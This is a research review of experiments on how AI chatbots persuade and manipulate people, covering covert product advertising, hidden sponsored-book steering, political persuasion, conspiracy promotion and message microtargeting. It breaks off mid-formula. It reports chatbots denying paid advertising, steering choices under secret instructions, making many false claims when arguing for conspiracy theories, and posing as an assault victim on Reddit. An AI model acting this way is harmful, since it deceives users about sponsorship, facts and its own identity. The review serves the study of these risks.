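A chatbot can describe the options as well as arrange them. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests from the conversation and worked suitable products into its answers. For example, it might recommend a particular calorie-counting app to someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan. They randomly assigned 179 people to a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements labelled with a small "Sponsored" link. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5,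 which made six groups of about 30. Participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing a cover letter, and thought the study was about chatbot personalities.

In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only four people clicked on it. More people tried to deal with the advertisements by talking to the chatbot, for instance by asking it to leave out a brand. One participant reported asking the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and being told it wasn't.

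People also rated the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without advertisements. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. When the researchers asked directly about advertising, participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

Two of the researchers later wrote in Inside Retail that the chatbot had "influenced people's choices about products". The experiment supports a weaker claim, because nobody had to buy or choose anything. Participants described how the chatbot had influenced them, and 27 asked it about an advertised product, but only seven clicked on any link in its answers. With about 30 people in each group, the differences in ratings are also uncertain.

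In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants discussed two products with a GPT-4 shopping assistant and made a hypothetical choice between them. The assistant had secret instructions to favour one product without lying. The researchers estimated that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other product. About 39% didn't notice the steering, and it also affected those who did.

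### Steering readers towards a sponsored book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most informative experiments on covert selling. The researchers asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading AI models. The software randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

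Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table shows the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
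| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference. All five models were about equally good at following that instruction. Labels and an upfront warning lowered the figure by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Trying to avoid notice made the chatbot less persuasive, lowering the figure by about 20 points.

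The chatbots mostly promoted the sponsored books by adding caveats to the others and describing them flatly, while describing the sponsored ones with enthusiasm. They rarely made things up. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot made the most use of caveats and flat descriptions for the other books, and fitting the recommendation to the reader also seemed to help. But the experiment left the choice of tactics to the models, so it doesn't prove that these tactics caused the readers' choices.

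A chatbot may also favour some products or flatter its user without an advertiser's instructions. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 chatbots with 660 prompts intended to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour, including praising the developer's own products, posing as a friend and changing the meaning of a text while summarising it. Other AI models judged the answers and found such behaviour in 48% of them on average. The rate was 79% for distorted summaries and 13% for bending the truth to agree with the user (sycophancy). These rates come from prompts designed to provoke this behaviour and models from 2024 or earlier, and they don't show whether the answers would change what users do.

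### Which book to choose, and whether to buy one

Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiments had to pick a book, so the chatbot only needed to influence which one. The researchers then offered each person a dollar for the book. Only 30% to 39% kept it, and the chatbots' persuasion did not significantly change that share. When participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions.

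Weak preferences could explain the equal shares, which Salvi and colleagues took as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people preferred a dollar, so they can't have cared very much which book they had picked. A chatbot can change a weak preference for one novel into a weak preference for another without making anyone want to read. The researchers had predicted that the chatbots would increase the share of people who kept their book, but this did not happen.

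Field trials test whether AI can get people to spend money they would otherwise have kept. In a 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues, an AI chatbot on a large retail platform raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, without increasing returns or lowering ratings. *Selling in the Wild* (Benjamin Tannenbaum, 2026) describes this trial and a larger one, in which Tannenbaum's company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites to see its own sales agent, a rival AI model or no agent. Some visitors to 20 of the sites could chat with human staff. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with the company's agent than with none. About 11% of visitors who started a chat bought something or took a similar step, such as booking a consultation, whether they talked to the agent or to a person.

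These figures should be treated with caution because the company was testing its own product. The paper also appeared in early October 2026, but its revenue measure subtracts refunds made until 30 October, so the reported gain can't yet account for all refunds. Even if the 10% is right, it is much smaller than the effect on book choices. If 3 in 100 visitors would buy without the agent and the whole gain came from new buyers, the agent would add one buyer for every 333 visitors. Some of those buyers may have bought only because the agent answered a question about sizes or delivery, which isn't manipulation.

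Tannenbaum also cites a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals, where more was at stake than the price of a book. Chatbots that didn't reveal they were machines sold as well as skilled staff, but purchases fell by more than 79.7% when the chatbot revealed this early on. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, and Tannenbaum's agent identified itself from the start. Still, the contrast with the "Sponsored" labels on eBooks, which had little effect, suggests that disclosure could matter more for larger purchases.

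None of these experiments tests whether a chatbot can change a view that someone has thought through. Someone choosing between unfamiliar books usually has no opinion to defend and loses little by accepting a suggestion. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas Maria can spend a week checking a fund before she moves her savings. In Tannenbaum's trial, the largest of these, the agent on the financial advice sites could book a consultation but couldn't recommend an investment, so the trial didn't test the sale that Maria's caller is trying to make.

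## Whether chatbots persuade by evidence or by exploiting psychology

Chatbots can also change opinions that people already hold, on topics such as immigration, taxes and who was behind the September 11 attacks. They might do this by finding the emotion or bias that works on each listener, as in the single-flaw argument, or simply by giving reasons. If they give reasons, a person who changes her mind may be responding sensibly to new information, and her best protection is to check the facts.

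### Eight strategies and 707 political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political statements with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

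Each model received one of eight instructions at random. Six each specified one strategy from research on political persuasion. Another described all of these strategies and let the model use any or none of them. The last told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The table compares each instruction with that plain instruction across all the experiments, and gives the number of fact-checkable claims the models made per conversation in the last experiment.

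| Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the plain instruction (pp) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue as politicians do in parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that similar or important people agree (social proof) | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
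| Be as persuasive as possible (plain instruction) | 0 | 4.3 |
| Appeal to the listener's core moral values (moral reframing) | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Ask about the listener's views and listen before arguing (deep canvassing) | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Models given the plain instruction shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to give facts shifted them by 10.6. Deep canvassing did worst, but it still moved people by nearly 7 points. The psychological strategies worked, but most did no better than letting the model argue as it liked.

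The free-choice result bears directly on premise 3, that a manipulator can easily find the approach that works on a given person. A model that could do this should have done best when it was free to pick any strategy, but these models did better when they had to stick to facts. However, the experiment covered only strategies that a respectable campaign might use. No model had instructions to frighten people, flatter them or wear them down.

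The researchers used GPT-4o to count the claims and compared its counts for 198 messages with those of two professional fact-checkers. They agreed closely (a correlation of 0.87). Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The estimated correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies to compare, it is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99. In a separate analysis of every combination of model, training and instruction, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

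Social proof is an exception to the pattern. In the last experiment, models using it made about as many claims as models with a free choice, but were 0.9 points less persuasive than models with the plain instruction, which made only a third as many. Perhaps many of the claims were about who supported the policy, and participants cared more about the policy itself. If so, the subject of the claims matters as well as their number.

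Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Argyle et al. found that interaction added little, but their study had far fewer participants, so Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate is probably better.

### Accuracy and the pressure for more facts

A search-enabled version of GPT-4o rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of the professionals. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the instruction to give facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in the last experiment, the figures were 72% and 82%.

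Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the 500 conversations that their statistical model expected to be the most persuasive. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were a side effect of producing so many claims rather than the cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less persuasive, although the difference could be due to chance. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, across all the conditions, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than models that made the same total number of claims with fewer errors.

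A manipulator doesn't seem to gain much by lying until he runs out of true claims to make.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

If persuasion depends on the number of claims made, AI should beat even very good human persuaders, because it writes faster than anyone can type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants exchanged messages about one of ten UK policies, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI models were instructed to give information. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

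| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
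| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to give information | about 13 |

The tournament winners, canvassers and debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When the researchers estimated each person's ability separately, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI. During the coaching, debaters could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

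In the most informative part of the second experiment, the researchers made the AI write like a debater. The unrestricted model replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. When the researchers slowed it to about 92 seconds per reply and cut its messages to roughly 50 words, it made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37, and was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters.

Under the restriction, participants' ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the partner understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only about half as much. If the AI's advantage had come mainly from charm or empathy, the ratings of understanding and enjoyment should have fallen the most.

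The researchers then compared the average number of claims with average persuasiveness across 13 groups, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasiveness between groups (R² = 0.89). This is an unusually close fit, but it comes from 13 averages, so it doesn't mean that counting the claims one person heard would predict how far her views moved.

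Persuasion may also depend on more than the number of claims. The figures for coaching imply that the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to about four and a half, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made about 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive or they were also persuading people in some other way. Any other method is hard to identify. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

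### Three reasons why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest three explanations for the power of numbers, and their data can't decide between them:

- **Accumulation:** each claim adds a little to the case.
- **A lucky hit:** the more claims a person hears, the more likely she is to hear the argument that she is most open to.
- **A cue:** people take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, whatever the arguments are.

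The lucky-hit explanation has the same structure as the single-flaw argument, with claims in place of levers. Suppose each claim has a 9% chance of moving a given listener. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 68% with 12 claims and 97% with 37, an increase of about 43%. The AI's actual effect rose from about 9.7 points at the slowed pace to about 13.8 at full speed, an increase of 42%. This match is weak evidence for the explanation, because 9% was chosen to fit the data. The result would look the same if every claim added something but less than the one before.

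A chatbot making claims also avoids the main problem that Maria's caller has. When his appeal to fear fails, she may hang up before he can try flattery. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in six or seven replies offers about six per reply, so a claim that doesn't persuade the reader does almost no harm, because the same message contains about five others.

Personalisation helped only slightly in the 2025 experiments, which is one reason to doubt the lucky-hit explanation. If Maria cares only about fees and her neighbour only about safety, a chatbot given this information should be far more persuasive than one without it. But the models may have been given the wrong information, since someone's age, party and current opinion don't necessarily reveal which fact would change that opinion.

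The cue explanation fits an experiment Petty and Cacioppo reported in 1984, in which people with little at stake agreed more with a message that contained more arguments, even when the arguments were weak. Participants in a paid survey about national policy usually have little at stake too. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone wasn't the cue. AI's influence also faded no faster than that of human persuaders, though it probably would have if people had been impressed only by the number of claims.

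To separate the explanations, researchers could hold the number of claims constant and vary how much they differ. Twelve versions of the same point should persuade as well as twelve different points if people respond only to the number of claims, but much less well if each person needs to hear a particular argument.

The answer affects how people could defend themselves. If the number of arguments works as a cue, it would help Maria to remember that a machine can produce 37 arguments for anything, so the number doesn't indicate how good the case is. If one argument changed her mind, she would have to check only that one, and premise 5 (that she must guard against every lever separately) would be wrong even though the chatbot had tried dozens. If every claim added a little, she would have to check many of them, which is so much more work that she might do better to look for a reliable summary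 from somebody else.

### True and false claims

The findings on claims do not establish that chatbots persuade by evidence, or that worries about manipulation are exaggerated, because evidence has to be true. In the debater experiments, people responded to false claims about as much as to true ones, and the number of accurate claims alone predicted the differences between groups less well than the total number of claims did (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89).

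Participants also showed almost no sign of noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at just 0.05 with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot.

The participants weren't necessarily careless. Few people know enough about ten different areas of policy to spot a wrong statistic mid-conversation, so a chatbot can exploit their respect for evidence. If it changes someone's mind with 37 true and relevant facts, it has given her reasons. If 11 of the 37 are invented, it has manipulated her by deceiving her, though the conversation could feel exactly the same to her.

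### Facts against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard test for the view that people respond to evidence. Many psychologists have thought that people believe in them because the beliefs meet needs, such as certainty or belonging to a group. On this view, believers at some level "want" to believe (manuscript of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024), so facts should hardly affect them.

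Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 conspiracy believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average. In a comment reported by MIT Sloan, Pennycook concluded that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did" as long as it relates to what people actually believe. *Just the facts*, a later experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversation in eight ways to find out what made it work, and the effect survived most of the changes.

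The psychologist Robbie Sutton accepts that the result is important but doesn't think it refutes the older theories. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, he compared conspiracy theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry after they eat it. Most participants still believed their theory after the conversation. The fall of a fifth in belief is therefore compatible with both views, because facts persuaded people who were expected to resist them, but something limited how far most of them changed their minds.

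### Facts for conspiracy theories

If chatbots persuade by evidence, they should be better at arguing people out of a false theory than into one, because there is more good evidence against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The paper revises an earlier version, whose main result was discussed above, and adds a fourth experiment, which raises the number of participants from 2,724 to 3,996.

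Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then was randomly assigned to a conversation in which a model argued for it or against it. Fact-checking suggested that 91% of the theories were false. The experiments had no control group, because earlier work had found that belief hardly changes without a persuasive conversation. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and how many of the claims in favour of the theory were clearly false.

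| Model | Change after arguing for | Change after arguing against | Clearly false claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

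On average, the models that were free to lie were about as good at creating false beliefs as at removing them. In the first experiment, though, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Claude raised belief in the theories more than Gemini did, even though its share of false claims was less than half as large, but the models differ in many other ways.

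Simply instructing the model to tell the truth cut the effect of arguing for the theories by almost two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against them about the same. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model set out to defend a theory but ended up arguing against it as it gathered accurate facts. Even when the instructed model did argue in favour, its effect was only 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's.

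This is compatible with the finding that true and false claims persuade equally well. Even if listeners give both kinds of claim the same weight, a persuader who has to stick to the truth will run short of material when the conclusion is false. On a disputed policy, where both sides have plenty of true facts, an instruction to be accurate might barely reduce a chatbot's influence.

The instruction also did not remove the problem for conspiracy theories. The model could still pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them, which is called paltering. In the most accurate quarter of ordinary GPT-4o's conversations, arguing for a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, though someone who checked each claim would have found little wrong. This resembles the caller's use of five true facts about the fund, except that the caller has to think of the facts himself.

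GPT-5.2 was the safest model in the fourth experiment. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points as a result. So a developer can build a model that resists such requests, but the other three companies' models mostly complied. One company's restraint is less reassuring because a manipulator can choose which model to use.

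Corrections also worked. After the conversations in the first experiment, the model rebutted each false claim in another session, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The correction came immediately and from the same source that had misled people, whereas people misled outside an experiment may not get one at all.

### Adding psychological tactics to a hidden goal

None of these experiments gave a chatbot the tactics of a con artist, but a smaller study came closer. In 2025 Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people make financial or emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict, while using one of three AI assistants. The first tried to help, the second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a worse option, and the third had the same hidden goal and a set of established psychological tactics for reaching it.

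In the financial decisions, 35.8% of people with the helpful assistant shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 62.3% with the assistant that had a hidden goal and 59.6% with the one that had both the hidden goal and explicit tactics. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. The hidden goal made a large difference, and the tactics apparently added nothing.

The study does not show that psychological tactics are useless. With fewer than 80 people per assistant, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. A language model with a hidden goal may also use flattery or selective warnings without being given a list, because its training data contains many descriptions and examples of them. In that case the list added nothing new. Salvi and colleagues' bookselling chatbots also chose their own tactics.

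Persuasion may also depend on who the speaker claims to be, which the choice between evidence and psychology leaves out. In an experiment that came to light in April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts posed as people such as a trauma counsellor and a victim of sexual assault. After protests from the forum's moderators and users, the researchers decided not to publish their results. A made-up story from a victim appeals to sympathy and also serves as testimony, which is a form of evidence. The case shows that models will use such a story, but it doesn't show how much the story helps them persuade people.

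### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Maria's caller wants her to sign, whatever she thinks of the fund. But most of the evidence on AI persuasion is about opinions, and what changes people's opinions may differ from what gets them to act.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people that measured changes in both opinions and behaviour. Participants talked to an AI and could then sign real petitions or give money to charity. In one case, the conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, a very large effect for a conversation with a stranger. But the effects on opinions and on behaviour weren't correlated. Giving information drove the changes in opinion, as in the earlier studies, but the researchers found no evidence that it drove the changes in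 behaviour.

This limits how far the results on claim density apply. They explain how chatbots change people's stated opinions on policy, but they may not explain how a chatbot would get someone to sign something, and one signature can be enough for a manipulator. A petition is also much easier to sign than a contract that moves someone's savings, since it costs nothing and most people never think of it again.

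Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used the finding when they designed their fourth experiment, in which AI and human canvassers each tried to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a British firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity over seven years. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to share concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, because this approach had worked well on behaviour before. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

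Information can therefore move people to act, at least when it is about what the act will accomplish. Similarly, frightening messages work better when they also say that the recommended action will help. Facts about why a cause is right may persuade someone that others should support it, but facts about what her own donation will buy give her a reason to donate.

The participants' ratings don't settle whether the facts persuaded them. They rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven methods the researchers asked about, including stirring emotions and making people anticipate regret. The gap was largest for helping people plan how they would act, and only third largest for giving facts about impact. But people who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation highly, so the ratings may mostly measure how convinced they felt. The sum was also small, and participants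 had only just received it, so nobody had to give up money they had counted on.

In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found a different gap between belief and action. Participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model had argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9, which could have been due to chance.

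A chatbot can thus raise someone's private belief in a theory without making her willing to repeat it in public, perhaps because she would be embarrassed if it turned out to be false. The posts were hypothetical, since the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories, and people may behave differently when the posts are real. Still, fear of embarrassment is one more barrier for a manipulator who needs people to pass his message on. It wouldn't stop Maria's caller, who would rather she told no one about the fund.

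## Finding the argument that works on a particular person

If Maria's caller had known that she tends to follow her colleagues, he could have skipped the warning and the flattery. Premise 3 is that a manipulator can easily discover such a tendency. This requires that people differ in what persuades them and that a persuader can find out what works on a given person.

Differences between people help a persuader only if they change which message is best. Suppose a fund has a pitch about safety and another about low fees. The safety pitch moves Maria by 8 points and her neighbour by 3, while the fee pitch moves Maria by 6 and her neighbour by 1. Maria is much easier to persuade, but the safety pitch is better for both, so a seller gains nothing by tailoring. Now suppose the safety pitch moves Maria by 8 points and her neighbour by 2, while the fee pitch moves Maria by 2 and her neighbour by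 8. Using either pitch on both people moves them by an average of 5 points, and giving each person the better pitch moves them by 8.

### Whether different people need different messages

Susceptibility scales are questionnaires that measure how easily a persuasion tactic sways someone, for example by asking whether they feel obliged to return favours. Maurits Kaptein and colleagues built one around Cialdini's original six principles. In a 2012 trial, they sent 73 people text messages encouraging them to snack less. Over two weeks, people whose messages suited their scores cut down more than those who got random or deliberately mismatched messages.

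Kaptein uses the term "persuasion profile" for a record of which persuasive techniques work on someone. A company can build one from behaviour, for example by noting that a customer opens emails that quote experts and deletes those about bestsellers. Kaptein and Dean Eckles found that people's responses to these techniques varied a lot compared with the average effect, so a technique that works on most people can put others off.

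*Susceptibility to social influence predicts behavior on Facebook* uses a scale that measures how much other people influence a user. A manipulator could use the scores to decide whom to approach with social proof, but not to find out whether another tactic would work better on the same person.

The effects of political messages vary less between groups of people. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments that tested 49 presidential campaign advertisements on 34,000 Americans. The effects were small, and they were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites this and related work as evidence that political messages sway different demographic groups in broadly similar ways.

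In the 2026 experiments that set AI against debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues divided participants by 14 characteristics into 49 overlapping groups. The AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of them. Only two characteristics reliably changed the size of its advantage:

- **Initial opinion:** The advantage was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among people fairly favourable to it, who had less room to move.
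- **Knowledge of the issue:** The advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among people who knew more.

These figures don't show that the same argument works on everyone, because the AI could adapt each conversation. Coppock's experiments are better evidence on that point, since they compared different people's reactions to the same advertisement. Individuals may still differ in ways that group averages don't show, but a persuader who knows only someone's party and age can't exploit those differences.

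### Matching a message to a profile

To tailor a message, a persuader needs information about the recipient. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites a finding that an algorithm with 300 of a person's Facebook likes can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse.

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, used Facebook likes to target advertisements at more than 3.5 million people. They wrote different versions for people high and low in extraversion or in openness to experience. Advertisements that matched a person's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. But purchases were rare, and one campaign for a beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million people and produced about 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 people.

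Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the design didn't rule out other explanations. Facebook's software decides separately for each advertisement which users in the target audience see it. The matched version may have reached people who were more likely to buy anyway, in which case the matching had less effect than it appeared to.

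Random assignment avoids this problem. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT wrote advertisements for different personalities. When people saw several iPhone advertisements, they said they would pay about $33 more for the phone in the advertisement written for extraverts for each standard deviation of extraversion. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one version. They still rated matching messages as more effective, but the match no longer had a significant effect on how much they said they would pay.

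How persuasive people rate a message can differ from how much it changes their minds. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* asked people to rate political advertisements and defends this method by citing a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and measures of attitudes or intentions. The link is real but leaves most of the variation unexplained. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality altered people's trust in it without consistently changing their donations.

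Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested political messages on one group of people, used machine learning to find which message worked best on each type of person, and tried the resulting targeting plan on new people. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeting beat the alternative strategies by an estimated 70% or more. But most of the gain came from one of the two policies tested, and targeting by more than one characteristic added no detectable benefit.

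Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 match messages to readers. They randomly assigned 8,587 Americans to read a 200-word message written for someone with their characteristics, one written for someone with different characteristics, one written for no one in particular, or no message. Each targeted message was based on one to nine facts about its intended reader, such as age, occupation and party. The table shows how many percentage points each type of message moved opinion, compared with no message.

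| Issue | Correct profile | Wrong profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The generic messages did better on average than the correctly tailored ones, although the difference could be due to chance. A profile of nine facts worked no better than a profile of one.

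Results were similar in conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of tailoring a model's replies to a participant. They gave models her opinion and her explanation of it, trained models on conversations that included this information, and used the information to choose between possible replies. Across the three methods, the average gain was 0.43 points, and none added more than 1 point in any experiment. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al.) also found no evidence that tailored messages beat a generic one.

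The best-known result on the other side comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, cite the study's main figure, an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion, which would turn an even chance into a 64% chance. This figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to humans without it, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with a machine. GPT-4 without the information didn't differ significantly from the human debaters, which suggests that the information helped but doesn't measure how much.

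### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare tailored messages with. Matz and colleagues mostly compared matched messages with mismatched ones. In Hackenburg and Margetts' data on NATO, the same comparison makes tailoring look powerful, because messages with the correct profile were almost six times as persuasive as those with the wrong one. But the correctly tailored messages were still a third less persuasive than the generic ones. Using the wrong profile made messages less persuasive than generic ones, and using the right profile recovered only part of that loss.

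How well the message is matched to the person also matters. Tappin and colleagues measured which message worked on which group, whereas GPT-4 had to guess from a list of facts. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have had a stereotyped idea of what, say, a religious Democrat in her fifties wants to hear. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) argues that demographic facts aren't enough and that tailoring needs psychological information, such as personality or moral values. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues gained less than a point even from using participants' own reasons for their opinions, which are richer than demographic facts.

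Even without a profile, a chatbot learns about a person as they talk. If Maria says that she worries about fees, it can discuss fees in its next reply. The experiments therefore measure only the value of knowing about her in advance, which may be small because she reveals so much in the conversation. To measure the value of adapting, researchers could compare a chatbot that responds to Maria with one that sends her replies written for somebody else.

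Tailoring probably has some effect. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a 2007 review by Seth Noar and colleagues of 57 studies, in which tailored health leaflets and letters changed behaviour more than their comparisons did. The average advantage was a correlation of about 0.07, which is as small as O'Keefe and Hoeken's figure for messages adapted to an audience's culture.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

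Election campaigns test many advertisements and keep the best. Hackenburg and colleagues automated this for a chatbot's replies with a reward model, a program that predicts how well a reply will do:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people, with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the change in opinion from the conversation so far.
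3. In new conversations, the chatbot wrote 12 possible replies at each turn, or 20 in the last experiment.
4. The reward model scored every reply, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It raised the persuasiveness of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. It added only 0.6 points to leading commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to select from.

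This fits the example of the sender with 20 messages, who gained little from testing them if they hardly differed. To put numbers on it for replies, suppose their true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with those effects. The expected gain from sending the reply with the highest score is

gain = r × s × e

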